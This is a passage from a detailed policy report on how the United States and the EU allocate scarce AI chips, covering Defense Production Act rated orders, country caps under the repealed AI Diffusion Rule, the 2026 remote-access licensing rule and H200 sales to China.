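Supporters attached the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill, because Congress passes one every year. Banks and Warren submitted their amendment on 2 September 2025. Two days later Roger Wicker, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, proposed a revised defence bill that included the requirement to offer chips to American firms first, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025).

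The Senate passed the defence bill on 9 October by 77 to 20. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reported that the chip provision was part of a package of supposedly uncontroversial amendments. Senators were voting on the whole defence bill, so the result doesn't show how many would have supported the GAIN AI Act by itself. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China* (2025) still called it a setback for the industry, which had tried to keep the measure out.

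The House had already passed its own defence bill in September without an equivalent provision, so negotiators from the two chambers had to decide whether to keep the Senate's. Over the next few weeks, Moolenaar and Banks introduced separate bills that narrowed the list of countries and added the exemption for trusted companies, which answered some of the objections. Nvidia nevertheless led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that got the measure removed from the final package, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. Banks was still angry a year later and confronted Huang about the campaign at a Senate hearing.

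Banks has since said, in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), that the Trump administration incorporated the bill's "core principles" into the January 2026 rule. This is true of the rule's certificates on delayed orders and diverted capacity, which resemble the bill's conditions on backlog and future supply, but the rule omits the public notice, the waiting period and the American buyer's right to take the chips. The listed key provisions of his next bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, don't include a right of first refusal either, but would require the Commerce Department to certify to Congress that exports won't undermine American supply.

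## Requiring suppliers to fill government orders first

The GAIN AI Act would have barred federal officials from choosing between American chip buyers, but Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets them do so for national defence. It allows the President to make companies fill rated orders before other work whenever he considers it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The Commerce Department runs the system for industrial goods, including chips, under part 700 of its regulations, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System.

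The original Act also let the government requisition property and set prices and wages, but Congress allowed those powers to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The remaining powers let officials move an order to the front of a chipmaker's queue, but they still have to pay for the chips.

### Whether the Act is in force

A clause in a stopgap funding bill extended the Act until 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). President Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*.

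Congress will probably need another stopgap funding bill. The White House budget office is preparing for one that runs to 31 March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), and Representative Joe Courtney expects something similar (Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*). The bill would not automatically extend the Defense Production Act, which has its own expiry date and would need its own clause, as it had in September.

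The Defense Production Act has lapsed before, most recently in October and November 2025. Some of the powers described here would survive another lapse. The Commerce Department also draws authority to prioritise orders from the Selective Service Act and related statutes, so some military orders could probably keep their priority. But the regulations cite only the Defense Production Act for the power to issue allocation orders, which control a supplier's output more broadly. The Congressional Research Service lists the section that protects suppliers from lawsuits as one of four with no expiry date.

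A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a longer renewal that would also narrow Title I. The President could use it only to address a formally declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Davidson, 2026), proposed in June, would attach this renewal to the annual defence bill. The condition might not restrain a President much, since he can declare a national emergency himself.

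### How a rated order works

The Commerce Department authorises other agencies, including the Defense Department, to rate orders for approved programmes. A private company can place a rated order only if it is filling one itself or has official permission. An AI laboratory therefore can't get priority for its orders by declaring its own work vital to national security.

The rating has two parts, as in DO-A7. The first part, DO or DX, sets the level of priority. DX orders go ahead of DO orders, and both go ahead of unrated orders. The second part identifies the programme (A7 is defence electronics and communications) and doesn't affect priority. The order must also give a delivery date, and "as soon as possible" doesn't count as one under the regulations, which CustomsMobile reproduces.

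The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. In an emergency, the buyer can shorten this to as little as six hours. The supplier can't refuse an order because it is sold out to ordinary customers. If it can't meet the delivery date even after delaying those customers' orders, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. It may refuse a buyer that won't accept its usual terms, but it can't charge more than it would for a comparable unrated order.

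A company can also refuse a rated order for a product it makes only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for that product in the past two years. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity, or the share of production, that it sold. Google's TPUs would have fallen under this exception when Google kept them all. Once Google sells TPUs to outside companies, a defence agency can claim a matching amount, although it is less clear whether renting them out through the cloud counts as a sale.

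A supplier that accepts a rated order has to change its schedule only if it would otherwise miss the required delivery date. In that case, it must divert products from unrated orders, even products that are finished and ready to ship. If two DO orders conflict, the supplier fills the one with the earlier delivery date first and uses the date of receipt only to break ties. Nvidia normally fills orders by the date they were placed, according to Huang.

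The supplier must also put the same rating on its orders for the parts it needs. In the regulations' example, a company with a DO-A3 order for a navigation system must use DO-A3 when it buys the semiconductors. The rating passes from contractor to subcontractor, so it can reach a chip vendor that has never dealt with the agency. It doesn't automatically cover production equipment, so a vendor would need separate permission to use a rating to get a packaging machine sooner.

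The Act shields a company from damages for anything that results directly or indirectly from complying with an order under it, so customers whose goods arrive late because of such an order can't normally recover their losses from the supplier. Eastern Air Lines sued McDonnell Douglas over jets that arrived late during the Vietnam War, and in 1976 a federal appeals court held that the protection could cover delays caused by informal government requests for priority as well as by formal ratings.

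A supplier that wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a chipmaker, but the government can also ask a court to order compliance. Part 700 changed in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, so a company that receives a rated order should check the current text for deadlines and exceptions.

### Controlling supply with allocation orders

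A rated order covers a particular purchase, while an allocation order lets the Commerce Department control more generally how a supplier uses its materials, services or factories. eCFR's *Allocation Actions* lists three types. A set-aside reserves capacity for rated orders that haven't arrived yet, such as a tenth of next quarter's accelerators. A directive requires a company to do something or stop doing it, for instance to move memory from one chip to another. An allotment sets the maximum quantity that may go to a particular defence use.

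The department may use these orders only if rated orders can't meet defence needs or would severely disrupt the economy for a long time. It must first write a plan that covers the quantities, the suppliers, the duration and the likely effect on civilian customers. It must also spread the burden fairly, so it normally couldn't place all of it on AMD and none on Nvidia.

A stricter test applies if the government wants to control how a material is distributed across the civilian market. The Secretary of Commerce must find in writing that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without a significant dislocation of the civilian market, enough to cause "appreciable hardship". The President must then approve the finding. The Congressional Research Service describes this test as a condition on Title I generally, but the regulation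 applies it only to allocation actions that control the civilian market, so an agency doesn't need the President to approve a finding every time it rates an order.

In August 2026, the government used this power to issue a directive that closely resembles a domestic-first rule for chips. It covers tungsten scrap and black mass, the shredded remains of lithium-ion batteries. Americans who sell these materials must allocate 100% of their monthly sales to US persons unless BIS grants an exception, Baker McKenzie explained. A company that gets permission to sell abroad may still need an ordinary export licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Restricts Exports of Black Mass, Tungsten Waste and Scrap* (2026).

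The President made his finding on 30 July, BIS published the rule on 6 August, and the rule took effect on 27 August for one year (Holland & Knight, 2026). A President who wanted all of a vendor's chips to go to Americans might be able to order that in four weeks, without the vote in Congress that the GAIN AI Act needed.

The president would need a new finding to cover chips. BIS asked for comments by 4 November on adding other materials, but according to Pillsbury, they must be consistent with the original determination, which concerns recoverable minerals. For chips, the hardest part would be showing that defence needs can't otherwise be met. The armed forces need only a small share of the world's AI chips, and rated orders could probably secure those without the government controlling the whole market. Officials could make the finding more easily if they treated commercial AI data centres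 as part of national defence. The Defense Production Act defines that term broadly, and courts tend to defer to presidents on national defence.

### A defence agency needs 5,000 accelerators

Suppose an American vendor can deliver 10,000 accelerators in June and has promised them all to three customers. On 2 March a defence agency places a DO-A7 order for 5,000, for delivery by 30 June. The vendor has until 23 March to answer. It has no spare chips, no other rated orders and no way to increase its June output, so it must accept the order and fill it with 5,000 of the chips it had promised to the three customers.

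The regulations don't specify which unrated customers should lose out. The vendor could cut all of them by half or protect the largest:

| Customer | Original June delivery | Every customer cut by half | Largest customer protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large American cloud company | 5,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| American neocloud | 3,500 | 1,750 | 0 |
| German company | 1,500 | 750 | 0 |
| Defence agency | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

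The vendor could also delay only the two American customers and deliver the German company's chips on time, because a rated order gives the government priority but doesn't require the vendor to serve other American customers before foreign ones.

If July and the following months are also full, some customers will have to wait longer. The vendor could keep its queue in order and push every later customer back by about half a month, the time it takes to make 5,000 chips. Or it could leave later deliveries alone and make the displaced customers wait for the first unreserved month. A displaced neocloud waiting for 3,500 chips would then lose about $10 million of rental income every 30 days, even at the $4.00 an hour that clouds charged for an H200 at the end of 2025. The vendor would lose very little, since the agency pays the normal price.

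If the vendor had already accepted a DO order for 8,000 of the June chips, however, it could spare only 2,000 by the end of the month and would have to offer the agency a later date. With a DX rating, the agency could displace the earlier DO order as well. The Pentagon reserves DX for a short list of its most important programmes, so the agency would rarely have this option.

An order of 5,000 chips is small for a vendor of Nvidia's size, probably less than half a percent of one quarter's sales. If a national project needed several hundred thousand, officials would have more reason to consider a set-aside, which at least gives the vendor time to plan.

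### Where the power ends

The vendor must pass the rating to its suppliers, but TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan, outside the reach of American law, so it could treat the vendor's rated order like any other. GE Aerospace's *Requirement 218 Rated Orders* (2012), a standard clause for the company's suppliers, says that the rating system "does not apply to international suppliers". The clause is old and comes from a single company, but it matches the usual limits of American jurisdiction.

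The power therefore applies to only one of the two stages of allocation. When an American designer divides its chips among customers, it must give the agency priority, wherever TSMC made the chips. But the rating can't force TSMC to move that designer ahead of Apple, or force SK Hynix to supply more memory. TSMC might agree anyway to please Washington. The Pentagon also has voluntary arrangements with some allied governments, including South Korea's, under which local companies can agree to put American defence orders first.

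Rated orders apply to factories in the United States, including TSMC's in Arizona. But chips made there under a rated order still need memory and advanced packaging, and most of both come from Asia. If a war or blockade cut off Taiwan, a rated order could secure little more than the chips already in American warehouses. It would cover those chips because a supplier that can't buy new parts in time must use its inventory to fill a rated order.

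### Uses for chips and AI computing so far

There is no well-known public example of a rated order for AI accelerators, but an agency could have placed one without the public knowing. Rated orders are purchase orders, and the regulations don't require anyone to publish them. The Defense Department has estimated that it places around 300,000 a year, some of which very likely cover military electronics containing ordinary chips.

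During the 2021 chip shortage, carmakers had to stop production lines because they couldn't get enough cheap chips. The Biden administration considered using the Defense Production Act, mainly to get information. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo asked chipmakers and their customers for data on stocks and orders, and warned that the government could compel them to answer if they refused. Compelling them would have used a different part of the Act from the one that authorises rated orders. Starting with information made sense, because officials couldn't otherwise have told which customers were short of chips and which were hoarding them.

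President Biden used the same information-gathering power for AI in an October 2023 executive order, which required developers of the most powerful models and owners of very large computing clusters to report to the Commerce Department. The order helped the government see who had large amounts of computing power, but it didn't redirect any chips. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Most recent high-profile uses of the Defense Production Act have involved funding. In October 2026, for example, the administration announced $150 million to increase petrol and diesel production (CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*). That money comes from Title III, which can pay for new capacity. Title I can only change who gets existing output. Two administrations used it during the pandemic to put vaccine-related contracts first.

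### Priority-rated orders in the European Union

The European Chips Act, in force since September 2023, includes a similar power but makes it much harder to use. An American agency can rate an order when there is no crisis, but in Europe the Council, which represents the member governments, must first activate a crisis stage on a proposal from the European Commission. It can do so only if serious disruption is causing significant shortages of chips or the materials for them. The shortages must also keep critical sectors, such as health, energy, transport or defence, from getting essential products or repairing the ones they have, with serious effects on society, the economy or security.

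The crisis stage lasts up to 12 months at first, and the Council can extend it. During that time the Commission may require certain companies to accept and prioritise orders for products the crisis has made scarce. The customer pays a fair and reasonable price. As in the United States, the supplier is protected if it has to break other contracts to comply, at least where a member state's law governs those contracts. A company that ignores the requirement faces penalties based on its turnover.

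The European power also binds fewer companies. It covers two kinds of factory with special status under the Act, "integrated production facilities" and "open EU foundries", which get faster permits and other help in return. It also covers chip companies that accepted the possibility of such orders when they took public money. The European duty is therefore closer to a condition of a subsidy, whereas an American supplier has no comparable way to stay outside the system.

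These limits leave almost no AI chip production to prioritise. Nvidia's accelerators are made outside the EU, and TSMC's joint venture in Dresden will use older processes to make chips mainly for cars and industry. The Commission could use this power to secure chips for ambulances or power stations, but not to get 5,000 accelerators for a European supercomputer.

The EU did not activate the crisis stage in autumn 2025, when a dispute over the Dutch-based chipmaker Nexperia interrupted supplies and European carmakers warned of stoppages. The Act's drafters had roughly this sort of shortage in mind. If the Council didn't act then, a shortage of AI chips seems unlikely to meet the test, since a data centre that opens six months late rarely threatens essential services.

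A chip company in the EU could also receive American and European priority orders for the same output. It must tell the Commission about any foreign priority order, and during a crisis the Commission can impose its own if the foreign order seriously affects critical sectors. In September 2025, the Commission began consulting on a revision of the Act, often called Chips Act 2.0, which could change the crisis test or the list of companies bound by these rules.

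### Arguments for and against compulsory priority

Defence agencies are badly placed in a first-come queue because they depend on yearly budgets, while the big cloud companies order far ahead. Without priority, an agency that discovers an urgent need in March might have to wait until the following year. A rated order solves that problem with fairly little intervention, because officials don't have to set a price, run a factory or judge every other customer's claim.

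Filling government orders first can't relieve the underlying shortage. *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* (Schadlow, 2025) found that the Act had filled gaps in particular emergencies but had a mixed record of strengthening the defence industry for the long term. Senator Warren was more favourable, calling the Act an important tool for bringing supply chains home and responding to emergencies (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Statement on Bipartisan Reauthorization of Defense Production Act*, 2025). Her point about supply chains applies mainly to Title III, because moving an order up the queue doesn't build factories.

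Customers displaced by government orders have a fair complaint, because they ordered early, may have borrowed money for a building, and can't recover their losses from the vendor. If the government wants chips urgently, it could compensate them. Compensation would also make officials consider whether they need the chips so soon. The existing rules offer a weaker safeguard by barring agencies from using a rated order to get more than they need, or to get it sooner than they need it.

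Compulsory priority may also discourage companies from holding stock. Suppose a vendor keeps 5,000 accelerators in reserve to replace faulty ones quickly. A rated order could take the whole reserve at the normal price. The vendor has 90 days to place a DO order for replacement parts, but that won't speed up production at a factory in Taiwan. If this happened often, the vendor would keep less in reserve. It probably wouldn't do so if it received only one modest order every few years, and in a severe shortage there is little spare stock to protect.

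Critics worry most about political favouritism. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that administrations of both parties have stretched the idea of national defence to subsidise industries they favour. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a recent case involving a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Both concern Title III funding. Rated orders leave less room for favouritism as long as the agency is buying for its own approved programme. The danger would grow if officials began to rate orders for commercial AI companies, because they would then decide which competing laboratory got its chips first.

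## Limiting how many chips each country can receive

A country limit sets how much computing power may go to a destination, and the buyers there have to share it. Unlike a rated order, which moves one government buyer to the front of the queue, it doesn't rank individual customers. The United States published the most ambitious system of this kind in January 2025, never enforced it and formally repealed it on 19 November 2026. The replacement is based less on how many chips a country has than on who uses them.

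### Three groups of countries

In the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could receive advanced chips without individual licences, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). BIS would normally refuse licences for sales to China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes. For the remaining countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, BIS would normally approve sales until a country reached its cap. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compared the system to the rationing that the Allied Powers used in the First World War.

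The default cap was 790 million TPP per country, and a government could raise it by up to 100% by making commitments to the United States, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). The default, which was the same for India as for Iceland, allowed about 49,900 H200s, at 15,832 TPP each, or roughly 22,000 of the more powerful B200s. A country that waited for better chips would have received the same computing power in fewer chips.

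The cap was cumulative and shared by every buyer in the country except those with special approval. If one company imported 40,000 H200s and another then asked for 20,000, only 9,900 would remain under the cap, so the second company would get less than half of what it wanted, however urgent its need. Hughes Hubbard & Reed warned that the rule had started a race for quota. In effect, buyers would have had to queue for the government's quota before the vendor's chips, and early, large orders would have done best in both queues.

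Small orders did not need a licence or count towards the cap, as long as each recipient imported no more than 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H200s. Thirty separate companies could have imported about 51,000 H200s in a year this way, more than the country's whole default quota. If one person or company owned all thirty, BIS would have had to find that out for itself.

### Where approved companies could put their chips

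Large companies could avoid the caps by becoming validated end users. A company from the middle group could apply for national status, which let it build data centres in specified places up to a specified size. Hughes Hubbard & Reed calculated that this could give one company more than six times the computing power otherwise available to its entire country. For a country with the default cap, the company's share would be about 300,000 H200s. The caps would therefore have restricted a medium-sized Polish cloud company much more than a national champion with the legal help to obtain this status.

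Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could apply for universal status, which covered data centres in most of the world. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their controlled computing power in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. According to the regulatory text on CustomsMobile, the count included chips owned by parent companies and subsidiaries, so a company could not avoid the limits by moving chips to an affiliate.

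For an American company with one million H200s, the limits would have worked out as follows:

| Location | Limit on H200s |
|---|---|
| United States | At least 500,000 |
| United States and the 18 allies together | At least 750,000 |
| All other permitted countries together | At most 250,000 |
| Any one of those other countries | At most 70,000 |

The company would have needed sites in at least four middle-group countries to use its full 250,000 chips. For every chip it installed there, it would have needed three in the United States or an allied country. The GAIN AI Act's exemption for trusted companies had a similar condition about keeping computing power at home, but it set no limit for each foreign country.

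### Why the caps never took effect

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The Trump administration argued that the rule would burden companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The caps remained in the printed regulations for another 18 months, until BIS formally repealed the rule.

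In March 2026, the press reported a draft that would have brought back quantity limits in another form. Orders of up to 1,000 chips of the GB300 class, Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, would have had a simpler review, and larger orders would have needed prior approval. For deployments of around 200,000 chips, foreign governments would have had to give commitments and invest in the United States. Even at the TPP of the B200, which is lower than the GB300's, 200,000 chips total 7.2 billion TPP, nine times the Diffusion Rule's default cap. The draft would have allowed very large projects on these conditions, whereas under the Diffusion Rule they would have had to apply for special status.

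BIS did not adopt these steps in its November 2026 rule. But the UAE had already agreed, in a separate deal, to invest in exchange for chips.

### Investing in America in exchange for chips

The United States and the UAE signed a framework on AI cooperation in May 2025. In July 2026, BIS approved the UAE government and certain companies to receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. The UAE in turn reaffirmed its commitment to make "matching investments" in American data centres and related infrastructure, according to BIS's *News and Updates*. BIS did not give the ratio or a deadline for these investments in its announcement.

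The July rule does not cap how many chips the UAE can receive. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that the rule identifies the parties that may receive chips without a licence, which Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) calls an entity-specific approval framework. BIS therefore limits licence-free access by controlling who is on the list. Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence.

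A matching investment costs the buyer less than the sum invested, because the buyer owns what it invests in. Suppose the ratio is one to one and a chip costs $30,000. The buyer must also put $30,000 into a share of an American data centre. If that investment earns 6% a year and the buyer could have earned 9% elsewhere, the condition costs it 3% of $30,000, or $900 a year. Over five years that is $4,500, which raises the effective price of the chip by 15%. If the buyer had planned to invest in American data centres anyway, the condition costs nothing. By contrast, a buyer that pays the 25% tariff on chips bound for China doesn't get the money back.

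Having to raise twice the capital also limits who can buy, since a sovereign wealth fund can do it easily but a start-up in Abu Dhabi probably can't. The UAE government could make the investment for smaller buyers, who would then pay the ordinary price, while taxpayers or the fund would bear the cost of the investment.

The deal does little for American customers who are already waiting for chips, because the matching data centres in the United States need chips too. If the UAE installs 100,000 chips at home and pays for a data centre of equal size in Texas, the vendor must supply 200,000 chips. More of the world's computing power ends up in the United States, but companies further back in the queue wait longer. The investment helps more when customers lack buildings and electricity, as some did in late 2025.

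### Which shipments need a licence since November 2026

On 19 November 2026, BIS put into effect "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", an interim rule that replaced the Diffusion Rule. It adds two licence requirements for exporting chips. One covers exports to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand but exempts American companies, and the other applies to data centres worldwide. Press accounts have tended to conflate the two or omit one. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* mentioned only the first and left out the exemption.

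The five-country licence requirement depends on where the chips go. BIS considers chips sent to these countries unusually likely to reach prohibited users, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Officials review each application individually and consider how well the country enforces its own export controls, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An exporter that files monthly reports doesn't need a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains.

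The worldwide requirement depends on who uses the chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the rule as covering access "to or for" such companies, so a Malaysian firm that rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese client also counts. The 12 million TPP threshold applies to the combined total for all such customers at one data centre, or at several that are linked and work as a single pool.

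It takes 758 H200s to exceed the limit of 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate of about 750. Two Chinese customers with 400 H200s each would therefore take a data centre over the threshold, though neither would alone. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low and notes that the Diffusion Rule had let companies export more than twice that amount as a small order.

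An older requirement also matters. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters. BIS now maintains that this always covered a data centre where such a company is the exclusive or main remote user, with more than half of the total computing power. The requirements combine as follows:

| Shipment of H200s | Licence needed? | Reason |
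|---|---|---|
| To an American cloud company in Malaysia with no Chinese clients | No | The recipient is American; the exporter must file monthly reports |
| To the same company, which rents 1,000 to Chinese clients | Yes | 15.8 million TPP exceeds the threshold |
| To a Malaysian company in Malaysia with no Chinese clients | Yes | Malaysia is one of the five countries |
| To a German data centre with 5,000 chips, 500 of them for one Chinese client | No | 7.9 million TPP, and a tenth of the capacity |
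| To a German data centre with 800 chips, 500 of them for one Chinese client | Yes | The client uses more than half of the capacity |
| To a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore | Yes | The buyer's parent is Chinese |
| To an approved company in the UAE with no Chinese clients | No | BIS has approved the company in advance |

The exemption for American companies gives them an advantage over local ones even though the rule sets no quota. Suppose a Malaysian cloud company and an American one each order 5,000 chips for their data centres in Johor. The American company can take delivery as soon as its building is ready, while the Malaysian company also has to wait for a licence. If Nvidia treats a missing licence like a missing power connection when it checks whether customers are ready, the American company gets its chips first.

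The rule also covers an earlier stage of allocation, when factories supply chip designers. Foundries and packaging companies now need a licence to hand over certain top-class chips unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized", so a designer with neither status could have a place in TSMC's queue and still be unable to collect its chips. Only designers from Taiwan and two groups of mostly friendly countries can qualify as authorized. Holland & Knight warned that Israeli designers would face immediate disruption unless BIS had already approved them individually.

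### Data centres that already have the chips

Unlike most export controls, this one can apply years after the chips are shipped. A data centre in Thailand that rents 600 H200s to Chinese companies is below the threshold. If it rents them another 200, the total reaches 12.7 million TPP and it needs permission from BIS, even though no chip has moved. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explained that BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country. Data centres that already provide a "significant" amount of computing to such companies must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. BIS didn't define "significant", but lawyers assume that anything above 12 million TPP qualifies.

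Exporters must ask foreign data centres how they check their customers, including who owns or controls them. Law firms disagree about what happens if a data centre won't answer. Holland & Knight and WilmerHale think BIS will presume that the exporter knew about a prohibited use. A&O Shearman describes a refusal as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping. A cautious exporter would hold the chips under either reading, but the difference could matter in court if an exporter shipped them anyway.

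The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. A data centre may provide any amount of computing for them as long as the exporter reports it. A Chinese social media company could rent 10,000 H200s in Singapore to choose which videos its users see, but not to generate the videos. Because the same chips can do both jobs, BIS would have to know what software a client runs to enforce the exception, and many data centres don't know that themselves.

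BIS may also lack the legal authority for parts of the rule. It used to advise that renting out computing power was not subject to export regulations, because the provider doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology. BIS also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have let it regulate such services, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale regards this as a sign that BIS may have thought it needed a new law. BIS's best answer is probably that it is still controlling the chips, wherever they are, rather than the rental service. That argument works better for a shipment to a data centre with known Chinese clients than for chips that an operator bought lawfully years ago.

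### How chips and computing power cross borders

Limiting chip sales to one country can fail if its companies can rent the chips elsewhere. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips after the United States tightened controls on China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Chinese companies couldn't buy the best chips but could apparently rent them in neighbouring countries. It suggests that some chips were probably smuggled into China as well, but that there was little reason to smuggle them when renting seemed legal.

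Chinese companies could also try to buy chips through their foreign offices. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) clarified that, since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell to a company with a Chinese parent, even if the company is outside China. Quartz (2026) explained that the requirement had been unclear for Chinese AI companies with operations in places such as Malaysia. Chips that such a company installed in Malaysia would have counted toward a quota for Malaysia rather than one for China, in the same way as chips for a Malaysian hospital.

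Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that Nvidia put on its "no sell" list in June 2025, is the best-known suspected case. The Vanguard USA, again relaying TechCrunch, reported that the US government wanted to add Megaspeed to a trade blacklist and that an alleged Chinese spy had links to the company. Nvidia's decision shows that its lawyers distrusted Megaspeed, and the officials presumably suspect it of something, but these suspicions and the alleged spy link do not establish that the company broke the law.

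The case could involve two accusations, which need to be judged separately. Moving controlled chips into China without a licence is smuggling, which nobody disputes is illegal. Whether companies could legally rent chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese clients is much less clear, because many believed they could until BIS announced its reading of the 2023 rule. BIS now advises companies that violated that rule to report themselves, but a firm that relied on the agency's earlier advice about cloud services could fairly complain that BIS had changed the rules after the fact.

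Companies could also evade the new threshold. A Chinese company could rent 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected data centres, 7,000 chips in total, without pushing any centre over 12 million TPP. The company couldn't easily train one large model on them, because training needs fast connections between chips, and connecting the sites would probably make BIS count them together. But it could use the chips to run finished models for millions of users. BIS can tell particular companies that they need a licence, but only after it notices the pattern.

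Some governments in the region have begun to collect their own information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Malaysia has a reason to cooperate, because the Commerce Department has said it may impose import restrictions, among other measures, on countries that tolerate evasion.

### Tracking chips after delivery

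The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require vendors to build location verification into controlled chips before exporting them. Vendors would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone to an unauthorized location. This would give officials a better way to count the chips that stay in each country, though the bill wouldn't limit how many a country receives.

One way to verify a chip's location is to time its reply to a trusted server. The server sends a message that only that chip can answer correctly, and the reply can't travel faster than light. Suppose a server in Singapore gets an answer within 2 milliseconds. Light travels about 600 kilometres in that time, there and back, so the chip can be no more than 300 kilometres away. It could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, because a reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds.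 A slow reply reveals much less about location, since a busy network can also delay the reply from a nearby chip.

Nvidia now requires foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, a location-checking program. The main difference from the bill is that Nvidia decides which customers must use the software and can change that decision. The American cloud providers that Nvidia left out of this requirement are also exempt from the five-country licence. For a large American-owned data centre in Malaysia, BIS therefore relies mainly on the exporter's monthly reports and the operator's honesty about its clients.

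Location checks can help catch smugglers, but they don't show who is renting a chip. If a company in Beijing rents a chip in Johor, the software will correctly report that the chip is in Johor. Finding the user requires customer records, and a client can hide its ownership behind a company in another country. A smuggler can also disconnect a server. Nvidia would see that the server had stopped reporting, but couldn't tell from that alone whether it had been smuggled, broken or switched off.

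The Semiconductor Industry Association opposes the bill. In March 2026, its chief executive, John Neuffer, called the proposed mechanisms untested and potentially infeasible, and warned that requiring them could undermine trust in American chips (SIA, 2026). His concern about trust is reasonable, because a foreign bank or ministry may not want hardware that reports to a server under American influence. But Nvidia has since required many foreign customers to use a form of location checking, which weakens his claim that the mechanisms may be infeasible.

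### What allies objected to and what the controls protect

The Diffusion Rule offended governments that considered themselves American allies. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the favoured group, although goods move freely within the Union. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected on the day the rule came out, arguing that selling chips to the whole EU without limits was in America's security interest. Poland, a NATO member, was in the same group as countries with no American security guarantee. Vendors also objected on commercial grounds, because a buyer that has used up its quota of American chips may look for a Chinese supplier.

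BIS's security argument for the new rule is that Chinese and other embargoed users could use large amounts of computing power to develop weapons of mass destruction faster, carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and disrupt the global military balance. These dangers are the same whether the chips are in Shanghai or Kuala Lumpur, so a control on remote use addresses them more directly than a cap on chips for Poland did. The weakness is that BIS must identify a data centre's customers and those customers' own customers.

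A country cap limits how many chips can leak from a country, an advantage its critics tended to overlook. If a country can import only 49,900 H200s, no more than that can leak from it, even if every data centre there lies about its clients. The small-order exception would have weakened this guarantee, and approved companies could have brought in far more. Still, a government that doubts its ability to investigate thousands of rental contracts might sensibly prefer a crude limit it can enforce by counting chips, even though most of the buyers it turned away would have done nothing wrong.

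## What happened to H200 sales to China in 2026

H200 sales to China are the main test so far of the January 2026 rule and its supply certificates. BIS approved sales of several hundred thousand chips, but the Chinese government let few of them into the country, and Nvidia stopped shipping them in November. The certificates seem to have had little to do with this outcome, though there is too little public information to rule them out as a cause.

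### From announcement to halt

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, and BIS issued its terms five weeks later. Beijing said nothing publicly at first, but Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese regulators had begun internal reviews and called in the country's technology companies.

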